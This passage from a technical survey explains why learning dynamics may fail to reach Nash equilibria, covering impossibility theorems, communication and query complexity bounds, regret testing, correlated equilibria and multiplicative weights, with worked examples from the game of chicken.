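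Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle of cells is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under a continuous form of fictitious play. They also give a polynomial-time test for stability. Each switch multiplies the players' running totals by a matrix, so a full lap multiplies them by the product of these matrices. For a stable cycle, this product has a single largest eigenvalue greater than 1, and each lap is longer than the last by that factor (about 9.9 for the game above). In games without ties, a cycle is stable if no profitable switch leads out of it.

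PPAD-hardness explains none of this, because the game is so small. These are failures of particular rules, and another rule might succeed.

### A game in which every continuous rule fails

Milionis and colleagues proved in 2023 that for some games, no deterministic learning rule is guaranteed to lead players to a Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The players' later strategies must depend continuously on their current ones, and players at a Nash equilibrium must stay there. The result holds even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs and unlimited computation.

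Their definition of convergence requires a Lyapunov function, a continuous function V on the space of strategies that measures progress. V must fall whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and stay constant on each connected set of equilibria.

The proof uses a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
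| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are pure equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Each differs from the next in one player's action, and that player is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of the two cells is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a six-sided ring.

Suppose a convergent rule existed. Since V keeps falling everywhere else, after some fixed time the rule would have carried every pair of strategies into a thin tube around the ring. The full space of strategies has no holes, so we can shrink a loop that runs around the ring to a single point, as if pulling a noose tight. Now apply the rule to every stage of this shrinking for that fixed time. The original loop stays where it is because it consists of equilibria, and all the later stages end up inside the tube. This would shrink the loop to a point without leaving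 the tube, which is impossible because the tube has a hole in the middle. (Milionis and colleagues make the same argument with a tool called the Conley index.)

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of convergence. Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam independently suggested an apparent counterexample, in which the ring is the rim of a disc. Points inside the disc move straight up until they reach the rim, and points elsewhere move towards the disc, so all players end up at an equilibrium. But players who start just above an equilibrium at the bottom of the rim cross the whole disc to reach one at the top. V would have to fall on the way, but it must have the same value at both equilibria, so this rule isn't convergent under the theorem's definition. The theorem therefore rules out steady progress towards the ring as a whole, but it does not show that some players must fail to reach an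 equilibrium.

The game is also degenerate. A small random change to its payoffs would almost certainly break the ring into a finite number of separate equilibria, and the proof would no longer apply. The result for approximate equilibria does survive small changes to the payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) calculates that the set of ε-approximate equilibria still has a hole for ε up to at least 0.09, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. But this version assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium, and a learner who could still gain 0.08 would normally keep moving.

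### Convergent dynamics that are hard to compute

Convergent dynamics exist for non-degenerate games. The simplest moves the players straight towards a chosen equilibrium z from any starting point, with the distance to z as the measure of progress. In the game of chicken, z might be the equilibrium where the row driver stops and the column driver goes. This is hardly learning, since the rule's designer must already know an equilibrium.

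Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras made this objection precise in 2026. They call a dynamic locally tractable if a single step takes polynomial time to compute, however many steps the players need. If the straight-line dynamic were locally tractable for every game, P would equal PPAD.

To find an equilibrium, we would compute one step and draw a line in that direction. The part of the line inside the space of strategies is a segment. Its interior points all use the same actions, and only its two endpoints can use fewer, so there are at most three sets of actions to test. In a two-player game, each test involves only linear equations and inequalities. In chicken, if both drivers stop with probability 0.6, the direction towards z is (0.4, −0.6), and the line from (0.6, 0.6) leaves the square at z = (1, 0).

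In their second family of dynamics, each equilibrium is reached from some starting points. A non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria, and we can order them by their positions along some line. Flat slices perpendicular to the line pass through every second equilibrium and divide the space into regions that each contain one of the remaining equilibria. Players on a slice move towards the equilibrium on it, and players in a region move towards the equilibrium inside it. Near a slice, the rule blends the two directions so that the motion stays continuous. In chicken, we can order the three equilibria by the probability that the row driver stops, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. The slice at 1/2 leads to the mixed equilibrium, and the regions on either side lead to the pure ones.

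If this family were locally tractable, NP would equal RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with errors in one direction only. We could then decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard, by picking a random point, computing one step and checking whether the line in that direction contains an equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, there are no slices and the step points straight at it. If there are several, the blending almost certainly makes the line miss them all.

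### Why progress would be hard to measure

Both results concern particular constructions. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras also proved, more generally, that if a locally tractable dynamic converged in every game and its measure of progress were computable in polynomial time, then PPAD would equal CLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS.

The proof reduces the search for an equilibrium to Iter, the PLS-complete problem in which a program sends each number either to itself or to a larger one. Here, each step of the learning rule increases a measure of progress until the players reach an equilibrium. The proof assumes that strategies are written with a limited number of digits and that play reaches an equilibrium after finitely many steps, possibly exponentially many.

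We represent each pair of strategies by a number that starts with its value of L and ends with a code for the pair. For example, suppose pair 37 has value 5, and f sends it to pair 12, which has value 6. Then C sends 537 to 612. The result is always larger because L has risen and its digits come first. C sends any number with the wrong value of L, such as 437, to itself. It sends the smallest number to the number for some starting pair.

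A solution to Iter is a number x that C sends to a larger number y, where C sends y to itself. C moves only numbers that represent real pairs of strategies, and only to other such numbers, so y represents a real pair. Since C leaves y unchanged, f must leave that pair unchanged. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, because f raises L at every pair that isn't one.

This reduces a PPAD-complete problem to a PLS-complete one, so PPAD would lie inside PLS and equal CLS. Researchers broadly believe that CLS is smaller than PPAD.

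This result, unlike the simulation argument, applies however long play lasts. In a potential game, the potential is an easily computed measure of progress. If PPAD and CLS differ, no locally tractable dynamic has such a measure for every game. Players might still get steadily closer to equilibrium, but no quantity that showed this could be computed quickly.

### The Impossibility Conjecture and the Proving Game

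Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjecture that the measure of progress makes no difference. Their Impossibility Conjecture states:

If a locally tractable dynamic that converges to Nash equilibria exists for every game, then P = PPAD.

They find it plausible mainly because economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for such a dynamic for decades without success. Their failure is weaker evidence than a theorem would be. They give a reason to think a proof will be difficult to find.

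An obvious way to prove the conjecture is to assume that such a dynamic exists, compute its steps at various points, and use them to find an equilibrium in polynomial time. This is a black-box proof, because it uses the dynamic's outputs without examining how it works. The proofs for the two families above have this form. The Proving Game tests whether the method can work in general.

Bob, the prover, is limited to polynomial time, and Alice has unlimited computing power. Given a two-player game G, Alice claims to have a convergent dynamic for it. Bob names points one at a time, and she tells him where the dynamic moves each of them. Bob wins if he finds an approximate equilibrium of G with inverse-polynomial error. Alice wins if he fails and she can then describe a convergent dynamic that agrees with all her answers. Bob's method counts as a proof only if he wins for every G.

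If P ≠ PPAD, Alice can always beat Bob on some game G. She answers each question with an exponentially small step towards the actions that earn more than the player's average. Bob could have calculated this step himself, so he learns nothing from her. Their conversation is therefore a polynomial-time algorithm, and it must fail on some games.

Alice now has to produce a dynamic that fits her answers. She picks an equilibrium T and draws a ball around each of Bob's points, with a radius far smaller than the steps she gave him. Outside the balls, her dynamic jumps directly to T. At the centre of each ball, it takes the step she gave Bob, and between the centre and the edge it blends the two.

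This dynamic could fail only if the players cycled from ball to ball without ever reaching the outside. The steps are so short that the balls in such a cycle would be very close together, so Alice's small steps would all point in nearly the same direction. To bring the players back, the pull towards T would have to cancel those steps. T would then lie almost exactly on a line between two points that Bob already knew, and he could have found an approximate equilibrium by searching that line.

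A proof of the conjecture would therefore have to use something besides the dynamic's answers, perhaps the program that computes them. Alice's final dynamic jumps to an equilibrium that she needed unlimited computing power to find, so it isn't known to be locally tractable. A proof that relied on local tractability might exclude this dynamic.

### Attractors instead of equilibria

A common defence of Nash equilibrium is that players will eventually reach it. The results above don't refute this claim for non-degenerate games, since the conjecture is open and players might use a rule that nobody has found yet. But even if the claim is correct, the simulation argument implies that reaching equilibrium may take too long to matter in some games. For familiar rules such as fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, the claim is false even in Shapley's game.

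Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore proposed starting from the dynamics and asking where they lead, as in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018). In the latest version of the proposal, players follow the replicator dynamic from a random starting point, and the outcome of the game is the resulting probability distribution over the dynamic's attractors. An attractor is a set of strategies that the dynamic approaches from all nearby starting points. It may be a single equilibrium, a cycle or something more complicated.

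In chicken, the driver who is initially more likely to stop ends up always stopping, and the other always goes. If the starting point is uniformly random, play reaches each pure equilibrium with probability 1/2 and the mixed one with probability 0. These probabilities show which of the three equilibria to expect, which Nash equilibrium alone does not determine. In Shapley's game, the predicted outcome is the six-cell cycle.

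Economists have made similar proposals. In *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008) introduced the TASP, the time average of play around a cycle like Shapley's, as a prediction for games whose mixed equilibria are unstable under learning. Biggar and Papadimitriou report that players who give more weight to recent rounds converge to it, and that several experimental studies have explored whether it predicts people's behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does.

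Predictions based on attractors depend on the choice of dynamic and the distribution of starting points, whereas a Nash equilibrium depends only on the payoffs. Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic agree on stable cycles, which makes the choice of dynamic less of a concern, but only for those two rules. Attractors can also be chaotic, even with two players, and a chaotic attractor may be of little use for predicting what anyone will do next.

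It is also unclear whether attractors are easier to compute than equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjecture that polynomial-time algorithms can describe all the attractors of the replicator dynamic and can find the one that a given starting point leads to. Biggar and Papadimitriou's test can check a proposed cycle quickly, but finding a stable cycle may still be hard. If these conjectures are false, the computational objection to Nash equilibrium will apply to attractors too.

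A simplified version is already practical for small games. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) used it to rank AI agents, including versions of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Each player in the game chooses an agent, and the payoffs come from the agents' results against one another. The method models populations that occasionally try a different agent and tend to adopt it if it does better. It then ranks the agents by the share of time the populations use them in the long run. The calculation takes polynomial time in the number of cells in the payoff table, but that number grows exponentially with the number of players and reaches ten billion when ten players each choose among ten agents.

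## Limits that hold when each player knows only its own payoffs

The simulation argument depends on the unproved assumption that PPAD contains hard problems, and it applies even when players know the whole game. Often, though, each player knows only its own payoffs and has to learn about the other players by watching what they do. Several limits for this situation need no such assumption, and they hold even if every player has unlimited computing power, because they concern how much players must find out from one another.

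### The 2003 theorem on uncoupled dynamics

A learning dynamic is uncoupled if no player's rule depends on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on their strategies and on the player's own payoffs. Fictitious play, regret matching and the replicator dynamic are uncoupled. A dynamic that moves players straight towards a chosen equilibrium is not uncoupled, because the equilibrium's position depends on everyone's payoffs.

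Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied rules under which strategies change smoothly over time:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

An uncoupled rule changes player i's strategy based only on x, all the players' current strategies, and uᵢ, player i's own payoff function. The rules considered here are deterministic and have no memory of earlier play. A rule is Nash-convergent for a family of games with exactly one equilibrium each if, in every game in the family, play converges to the equilibrium from any starting point and small disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially fast. The theorem is that for some games Γ₀, no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for any such family that contains all the games close to Γ₀.

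In one of their two examples, three players stand in a circle, and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. Player i has these payoffs:

| | Next player chooses A | Next player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | aᵢ |
| **B** | 1 | 0 |

If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose A with probability 0.5. If a₃ rises to 1.04, player 3 is willing to randomise only if player 1 chooses A with probability 0.51, so the equilibrium moves to (0.51, 0.5, 0.5). A convergent rule must keep player 1 still at this point. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1 still at the same point in the original game, where player 1's probability should be moving back to 0.5.

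The same is true of the other two players and of any small displacement. So near the equilibrium, a change in a player's own strategy has no direct effect on how that strategy moves. Every diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ is therefore zero, and the eigenvalues add up to zero. For disturbances to die out, all the eigenvalues would need negative real parts, which is impossible if their sum is zero.

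The proof makes no assumption about the players' goals, so it applies to rules that ignore payoffs as well as rules that try to increase them. The 2023 impossibility theorem also applies to rules that use everyone's payoffs, but it needs a degenerate game, whereas this proof still holds when the payoffs change slightly. Uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to such a family can amount to knowing the other player's payoffs.

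### Memory and randomness

One way around the theorem is to give players some memory. A "higher-order" rule keeps extra internal variables, which let a player respond to trends as well as to current strategies. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), for any given mixed equilibrium, some higher-order rule can stabilise it, but every such rule fails in some game where players want to choose different actions. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example of two four-player games with the same payoff tables and a shared mixed equilibrium. In one, the players affect one another in a cycle, and in the other they play in pairs. A version of the replicator dynamic that anticipates changes can reach the equilibrium in the cycle but not in the pairs.

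In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds are certain to eventually reach a pure equilibrium, if one exists. Remembering only one round isn't enough in general, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) note in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, which extends the study of uncoupled learning to quantum games.

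Players can reach a pure equilibrium if each repeats its action when nobody's action changed between the last two rounds and its own was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Once they have hit a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes action again. But they have to hit it by chance, which takes about 10¹² rounds on average with twenty players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium.

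### Play as communication

We can show that every uncoupled rule is slow by treating play as communication between the players. Each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs, and the only messages it receives are the others' actions in each round. If two players have 1,000 actions each, a round conveys at most about 20 bits. If finding an equilibrium requires exchanging a million bits, they must play at least 50,000 rounds, whatever rule they follow.

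The communication complexity of a task is the number of bits that the best protocol needs in the worst case. Conitzer and Sandholm first observed that a lower bound on this number is also a lower bound on the length of play. Upper bounds carry over too, because players can encode the messages of any protocol in their actions. The lower bound requires that players see only actions and not exact mixed strategies, since a single probability with enough digits could encode an entire payoff table.

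Hart and Mansour proved bounds for games with many players in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007) and published the full version as *How long to equilibrium?* (2010). For pure equilibria, they start from the disjointness problem, in which two people each hold a subset of the same set and must determine whether the subsets overlap. In the worst case, a deterministic protocol needs as many bits as the set has elements.

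A game with n players and two actions each has 2ⁿ possible combinations of actions. The players form two teams, and each team has its own subset of these combinations. Members of a team earn 2 if the combination played is in their team's subset. If it isn't, two of them play matching pennies against each other, so one of them always wants to switch. A combination is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it belongs to both subsets. With twenty players, finding a pure equilibrium or establishing that none exists can take 2²⁰ bits of communication, or more than 52,000 rounds. The number of bits is still exponential in n, at least about 2^(n/2), in games with four actions per player where better-response play always stops.

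For exact mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour build a family of n-player games that differ only in player 2's payoffs. Each game has a different equilibrium probability for player 1, who must therefore learn which game it is in. This takes 2ⁿ⁻² bits of communication, or 262,144 for twenty players. But these equilibria are almost identical. With twenty players, player 1's probability always lies between 0.5 and about 0.500003. If everyone tosses a fair coin, they reach a very accurate approximate equilibrium in all of these games without communicating. Hart and Mansour acknowledge that their methods do not seem to work for approximate equilibria.

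### Approximate equilibria

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved the first bounds for approximate equilibria, and Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, strengthened the two-player one:

| | Game | Accuracy | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mansour | n players, two actions each | exact | at least about 2ⁿ |
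| Babichenko and Rubinstein | n players, two actions each | some constant ε | 2^(Ω(n)) |
| Babichenko and Rubinstein | two players, N actions each | some constant ε | N^c for some c > 0 |
| Göös and Rubinstein | two players, N actions each | some constant ε | N^(2−o(1)) |

The bounds for approximate equilibria also apply to randomised rules. The n-player bound holds even if a small constant fraction of the players are allowed to play badly.

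The proof splits an End-of-Line problem between Alice and Bob. For each vertex, Alice has long lists of bits and Bob has a position in each list. The bits at Bob's positions show whether a path passes through the vertex and where it goes next, so neither can follow a path alone. A general theorem converts the number of queries needed to find an end of a path into a number of bits that Alice and Bob must exchange.

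The next step turns this into a game like the one in Rubinstein's proof about computing time, in which Alice and Bob choose points and are both satisfied only at a fixed point of a function f. Bob's payoff depends on f, which he can't calculate here because it depends on Alice's lists. The game therefore also rewards Bob for naming the vertex near Alice's point and his positions for that vertex, and rewards Alice for naming the bits at those positions. Bob's payoff uses the bits Alice names, so each player's payoff table depends only on what that player already knows. In any sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium, the two nearly always name the correct vertex, positions and bits, and their points reveal the end of a path.

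Each action must include a record of this exchange, so a longer exchange makes the game much larger. Göös and Rubinstein reduced the exchange to a constant number of bits by using a graph in which each vertex has only a few possible neighbours. Their bound nearly matches the obvious protocol, in which one player sends its whole payoff table of N² entries and the other computes an equilibrium.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is the hard part, since describing one takes only about log² N bits and checking it takes very few. The difficulty also depends on the accuracy ε. Neither paper gives a useful value for ε, and at ε = 0.382 a number of bits polynomial in log N is enough. Less demanding solutions can also require less communication. An approximate correlated equilibrium, for example, needs only about N log N bits.

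### Payoff queries

In the query model, an algorithm knows even less than the players do. It starts with no payoffs, and each query reveals the players' payoffs for one combination of actions. Researchers who must run a simulation to find each payoff are in this position. Lower bounds on communication imply lower bounds on queries, because Alice and Bob could answer each query by announcing their payoffs, which takes only a few bits.

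Finding an equilibrium can take many payoff queries even when it takes little communication. Two players who know that their game is zero-sum need no communication, because each can work out the other's payoffs from its own. But *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) shows that finding an exact equilibrium of such a game with k actions per player can take k² queries, one for every cell of the payoff matrix.

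A simple deterministic algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with error ε = 1/2 by querying one row and one column of the k × k payoff table. This takes 2k − 1 queries, or 1,999 of the million cells when k = 1,000. But for any fixed ε below 1/2, *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) proves that a deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to k². The bound of Göös and Rubinstein implies that randomised algorithms need nearly as many, but only for the small constant error in that bound.

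*Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) showed that in games with n players and two actions each, randomised algorithms need exponentially many queries to find a well-supported approximate equilibrium, in which players use only actions that are nearly best responses. *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2015) extended this to ordinary approximate equilibria with a lower bound of 2^(Ω(n/log n)), which Rubinstein later raised to 2^(Ω(n)).

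These bounds concern games with arbitrary payoffs, and structure can make the task much easier. For example, in a congestion game where all players travel between the same two points on a network without loops, an algorithm can learn every delay with at most one query per player per road. With 50 players and 20 roads, that is at most 1,000 queries.

### Regret testing

Some uncoupled rules do bring players close to equilibrium in every two-player game. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes one for players who see only their own payoffs and may not know they have an opponent.

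Each player has a mixed strategy and draws an action from it in every round. Occasionally it picks an action uniformly at random instead. After many rounds, it compares its average payoff in the normal rounds with the average for each action it tried in the random ones. If some action did better by more than a fixed tolerance, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random, and any mixed strategy can be chosen. Otherwise it keeps the old one. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, a player who averaged 0.50 in normal rounds would switch if one action had averaged 0.58 in the random rounds.

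Players who are far from equilibrium soon notice that they could do better, and they keep switching strategies until they happen to pick ones close to an equilibrium. They then keep those strategies for a long time, because neither player can find a noticeably better action. Foster and Young prove that for any two-player game and any ε > 0, suitable settings make the players' strategies an ε-approximate equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time.

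Regret testing's guarantee is compatible with the 2003 theorem, which concerns deterministic rules that depend only on current strategies. Regret testing is random, so two players with the same mixed strategy in one period may have different ones in the next. The guarantee is weaker than convergence, since chance can make players abandon an equilibrium. Foster and Young get convergence in probability by gradually tightening the rule's parameters, and Germano and Lugosi modify the rule so that strategies converge with probability 1.

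Foster and Young's procedure can be very slow. For a game with two actions per player and ε = 0.1, their formulas give a tolerance of about 0.0002, hats with 54,306 tickets, and days of about 7 × 10¹⁷ rounds. At a billion rounds per second, one day would last about 21 years. These settings are sufficient but not necessary, so shorter days may work. But the number of hats grows exponentially with the number of actions. With ten actions and only 100 tickets per hat, there are about 4 trillion hats. According to Babichenko and Rubinstein, all the uncoupled rules known to reach approximate equilibria in general games rely on this kind of exhaustive search.

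Ben Daniel (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Selector Advice and Oblivious Equilibrium Search*, calculated how unlikely a blind guess is to succeed. Suppose we must propose a pair of strategies before seeing any payoffs, in a symmetric game with N actions where the two players' payoffs always add up to 1. For a fixed ε below 1/2, even the best way of guessing has a worst-case chance of success of about

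2^(−(log₂ N)² / (4[1 − H(1/2 + ε)])),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For a million actions and ε = 0.25, this is about 2⁻⁵³⁰. Yet these games are easy for players who use their payoffs. Roughgarden describes an uncoupled rule, smooth fictitious play, in which players favour actions that would have done well so far. In two-player zero-sum games, their average strategies form an ε-approximate equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to log N/ε².

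For games with many players, the communication bound implies that play must be exponentially long in the worst case. The bound is much weaker for two players, who could use their actions to communicate their payoff tables. One player could then calculate an equilibrium and announce it the same way, and the whole process would take roughly N² rounds. This rule would be uncoupled, though not a very natural way to learn. Limited information therefore doesn't explain why regret testing takes exponentially long in two-player games.

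### When agents can share their payoffs

Agents that can send one another their payoffs do not need to infer them from play. In a two-player game with 1,000 actions each, one player's payoff table with 32-bit entries takes up 4 megabytes. AI agents on the same network could easily exchange such tables, provided they are willing to share them and report them honestly.

With fifty players and two actions each, a full payoff table has about 10¹⁵ entries per player, which may be too many to send. But if the game is polymatrix, each player can describe its payoffs with 196 numbers. The exponential communication bound therefore matters only for games whose payoffs the players can't describe briefly.

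After the players share their payoffs, someone still has to compute an equilibrium, and the PPAD-hardness results for two-player and polymatrix games apply even when the whole game is known. An agent that has received all 9,800 numbers in the fifty-player game knows the full game, but no known algorithm finds an equilibrium quickly in all games of this kind as the number of players grows.

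## Correlated equilibria and what no-regret learners do reach

Even agents that have identical payoffs may be unable to find a Nash equilibrium quickly. Finding an equilibrium is much easier if the players don't have to randomise independently. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, in which the players' actions can depend on a shared signal. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) quotes the economist Roger Myerson's view that most intelligent aliens would have discovered correlated equilibrium before Nash equilibrium. Simple learning rules lead to approximate correlated equilibria in any game with a manageable number of actions per player.

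### A traffic light for chicken

In the game of chicken, each driver earns 4 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver earns 5 and the other earns 1. Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. A driver who sees red knows that the other will go, so she earns 1 by stopping and would earn 0 by going. A driver who sees green earns 5 by going and would earn 4 by stopping. Both therefore obey the light. They never crash, and each earns 3 on average, compared with 2.5 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

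A different light gives each driver an even higher average payoff, about 3.33. It shows red to both drivers a third of the time, and otherwise shows green to one of them at random and red to the other. A driver who sees red expects 2.5 whether she stops or goes, so she has no reason to disobey.

In general, a signal draws a combination of actions a from a joint distribution μ and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every function φ that replaces each of the player's actions with another (or leaves it alone),

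E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)].

A coarse correlated equilibrium only has to deter players from committing to a fixed action b before they see the signal:

E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)].

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In chicken, the correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same, because committing to "always go" changes a driver's behaviour only at red lights and so is the same as disobeying them.

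Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria differ once there is a third action. Suppose a driver can also skid to a halt, which has the same effect on the other driver as stopping but costs 0.5 in worn tyres. Now let a red light mean "skid". Each driver earns 0.5 at red and 5 at green, an average of 2.75. A driver who committed to always stopping would average only 2.5, because she would stop at green lights too. Committing to always going would also average 2.5. Following the lights is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who sees red would do better to stop normally.

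### Regret and swap regret

These two conditions have counterparts for a player who learns over T rounds. Let xₜ be the player's mixed strategy in round t, and uₜ(a) the payoff that action a would have earned. The player's regret is

max_b (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(b) − uₜ(xₜ)],

which is how much more it would have earned per round with the best fixed action. Its swap regret is

max_φ (1/T) Σₜ Σₐ xₜ(a)[uₜ(φ(a)) − uₜ(a)],

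which is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another. A driver who follows the skidding light has a regret of −0.25 and a swap regret of 0.25.

If every player's regret is at most ε, the history of play is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The history defines a distribution over joint actions, which picks one of the T rounds at random and draws each player's action from the strategy it used in that round. Under this distribution, a player's expected gain from committing to action b is the average of uₜ(b) − uₜ(xₜ) over all rounds, which is at most the player's regret and so at most ε. The same argument with φ in place of b shows that low swap regret for every player gives an approximate correlated equilibrium.

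Two drivers who take turns going produce the same distribution of play as the first traffic light, without any actual signal. They choose independently in each round, but their choices are correlated over the whole history because they both switch at the same time.

### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative weights algorithm guarantees low regret whatever the other players do. It gives each of n actions a weight, initially 1, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every action a by

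e^(ηuₜ(a)),

where η is a step size and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With η = 0.04, an action that has earned 100 more in total than another is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. The player needs to know what every action would have earned, but not the other players' payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled.

To bound the regret, let Wₜ be the sum of the weights at the start of round t. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables,

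ln(Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ) ≤ ηuₜ(xₜ) + η²/8.

Adding this up over all rounds, with W₁ = n, gives an upper limit on the final sum of weights in terms of the player's total payoff. The final sum is also at least as large as the weight of the best action, which is e to the power of η times that action's total payoff. Combining the two limits gives

regret ≤ ln n/(ηT) + η/8.

The best step size is η = √(8 ln n/T), which makes the regret at most √(ln n/(2T)). To bring it down to ε, the player therefore needs

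T = ln n/(2ε²)

rounds. For 100 actions and ε = 0.01, this is about 23,000 rounds, with η = 0.04. A million actions take only three times as long, about 69,000 rounds.

### Averages in zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies of low-regret players also form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Let v be the row player's average payoff over the history, and let x̄ and ȳ be the row and column players' average strategies. If the row player's regret is at most ε, no row action earns more than v + ε against ȳ. If the column player's regret is at most ε, x̄ earns at least v − ε against every column action, and therefore against ȳ. The row player can then gain at most 2ε by switching from x̄. The same bound holds for the column player, so x̄ and ȳ form a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

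The argument relies on the column player's loss being the row player's gain, so it fails in chicken. If the drivers' history matches the second traffic light, neither has any regret, and each stops two-thirds of the time. But if each independently stopped with probability two-thirds, going would earn 3.33 on average and stopping only 3, so they would not be at an equilibrium.

Even in zero-sum games, the players' latest strategies may never converge. Suppose two players play matching pennies for a payoff of 1, both using multiplicative weights with η = 0.04. The row player starts by playing heads with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.55. The row player moves towards the column player's more frequent side, the column player moves away from the row player's, and their strategies circle the equilibrium about once every 314 rounds. After 3,500 rounds they have circled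 it 11 times and are about twice as far from it as when they started. Yet if both played their average strategies, neither could gain more than about 0.02 by switching. A player who wants to play the equilibrium must therefore track its average strategy and play that instead of its latest one. Variants called optimistic methods predict the next round's payoffs from the last round's, and can make the latest strategies converge too.

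### Linear inequalities instead of fixed points

Correlated equilibria avoid PPAD-hardness in ordinary payoff tables because linear inequalities describe them completely. In chicken, let p(SG) be the probability that the row driver stops and the column driver goes, and define p(SS), p(GS) and p(GG) likewise. A row driver who is told to stop would gain p(SS) − p(SG) by going instead, so obeying requires p(SS) ≤ p(SG). The other three conditions are similar. Under all four, neither p(SS) nor p(GG) can exceed p(SG) or p(GS).

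A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy the condition that the drivers choose independently:

p(SS) × p(GG) = p(SG) × p(GS).

This equation isn't linear, and only three correlated equilibria satisfy it. One is the mixed equilibrium, where all four probabilities are equal, and the other two are the pure equilibria, where either p(SG) or p(GS) is 1. The first traffic light is the midpoint between the two pure equilibria, and it satisfies all the inequalities but not the equation.

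For two players with 100 actions each, a correlated equilibrium consists of 10,000 probabilities that must satisfy 19,800 inequalities. Linear programming can solve a problem of this size. It can also find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which in chicken is the second traffic light.

### Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method

With fifty players and two actions each, there are about 10¹⁵ unknown probabilities but only 100 inequalities, since each player can replace either action with the other. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden avoid writing down the probabilities by working with the dual linear program, which has only 100 variables. A solution to the dual gives each replacement a non-negative weight so that the weighted gains add up to a positive number for every combination of actions. Such weights can't exist if the game has a correlated equilibrium, because no replacement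 gains anything on average under a correlated equilibrium.

Their method, known as "ellipsoid against hope", uses the ellipsoid algorithm to search for the weights anyway. The algorithm keeps a region that must contain any solution there is. It tests the point at the region's centre and, if that point fails, cuts away part of the region.

Every test fails, because the players can always randomise so that the weighted gains cancel out. Suppose the weight is 2 for replacing stop with go and 1 for replacing go with stop. If the driver stops with probability 1/3, the flow from stop to go is 1/3 × 2 and the flow back is 2/3 × 1. Both equal 2/3, so the replacements gain nothing in total, whatever the other players do. If every player does this, the expected total is zero, so the total can't be positive for every combination of actions.

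After polynomially many failures, the region is too small to contain a solution. The independent strategies used in the tests then together rule out all possible weights. By duality, some mixture of these strategies is a correlated equilibrium, and a much smaller linear program finds it. The argument also proves, without a fixed-point theorem, that a correlated equilibrium always exists.

The method needs a fast way to calculate expected payoffs when the players randomise independently, and polymatrix games have one. It also needs each player to have a manageable number of actions. Poker players have too many, because each action is a complete strategy that specifies what to do in every situation that might arise.

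### How quickly swap regret can fall

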